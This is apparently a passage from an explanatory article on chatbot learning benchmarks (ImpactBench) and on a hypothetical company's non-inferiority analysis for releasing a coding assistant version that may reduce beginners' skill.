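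These are stress tests, so the results don't mean that chatbots undermine learning in 84% of ordinary conversations. The scoring also needs more work. The automated judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases checked, but the experts agreed least with one another about whether a chatbot was supporting learning step by step. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it ranked at the top on both kinds of test along with GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. Those rankings may be deserved, but a judge from another company would make them easier to trust.

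Archiwaranguprok and colleagues offer no evidence that the scores predict what happens to users. They state that the benchmark measures behaviours that may indicate an effect, and that passing a test doesn't show that anyone becomes a better learner. The Turkish school trial gives only weak support for such a link, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, and either could have affected the results.

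Researchers could test the benchmark by randomly assigning students to the ten models and comparing their learning with the models' scores. With only ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Until somebody does this, the programming company can use ImpactBench to find behaviours worth fixing in B, but not to estimate how much skill its customers would lose.

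### Deciding whether to release version B

Suppose the company has run its evaluation. B won 56% of 1,490 votes, with an interval from about 52.5% to 59.5%, so customers probably prefer it. On the skill test a month after practice ended, B's users scored 0.065 standard deviations lower than A's. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.15 to +0.02, and the company had decided to permit a loss of up to 0.10.

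The company had agreed to release B only if it could rule out a loss greater than 0.10, and it cannot, because losses between 0.10 and 0.15 are still compatible with the data. The interval includes zero, so B is not significantly worse, but that is not enough to justify release. If it were, a company could get almost any product approved by running a trial too small to find a problem.

The trial doesn't show that B breaks the limit either, since the best estimate is within it. If the company had no other information about B, it could estimate about a 21% chance that the true loss exceeds 0.10 and about a 93% chance that B is worse than A by any amount.

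A larger trial may not help much. An interval this wide corresponds to about 1,060 people per group without adjusting for earlier scores. If B has no effect on skill, a trial with 1,570 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 0.10. But if the true loss is 0.065, the company would need about 12,800 per group to have the same chance.

It would probably do better to change B, for example by having it ask learners to attempt each problem before it writes code, and then test the new version. It might also consider B for experienced programmers who only want working code, but that is a separate decision that needs its own main outcome. A higher win rate would not justify giving B to beginners, because it would not change the interval for lost skill. For now, beginners should keep version A.
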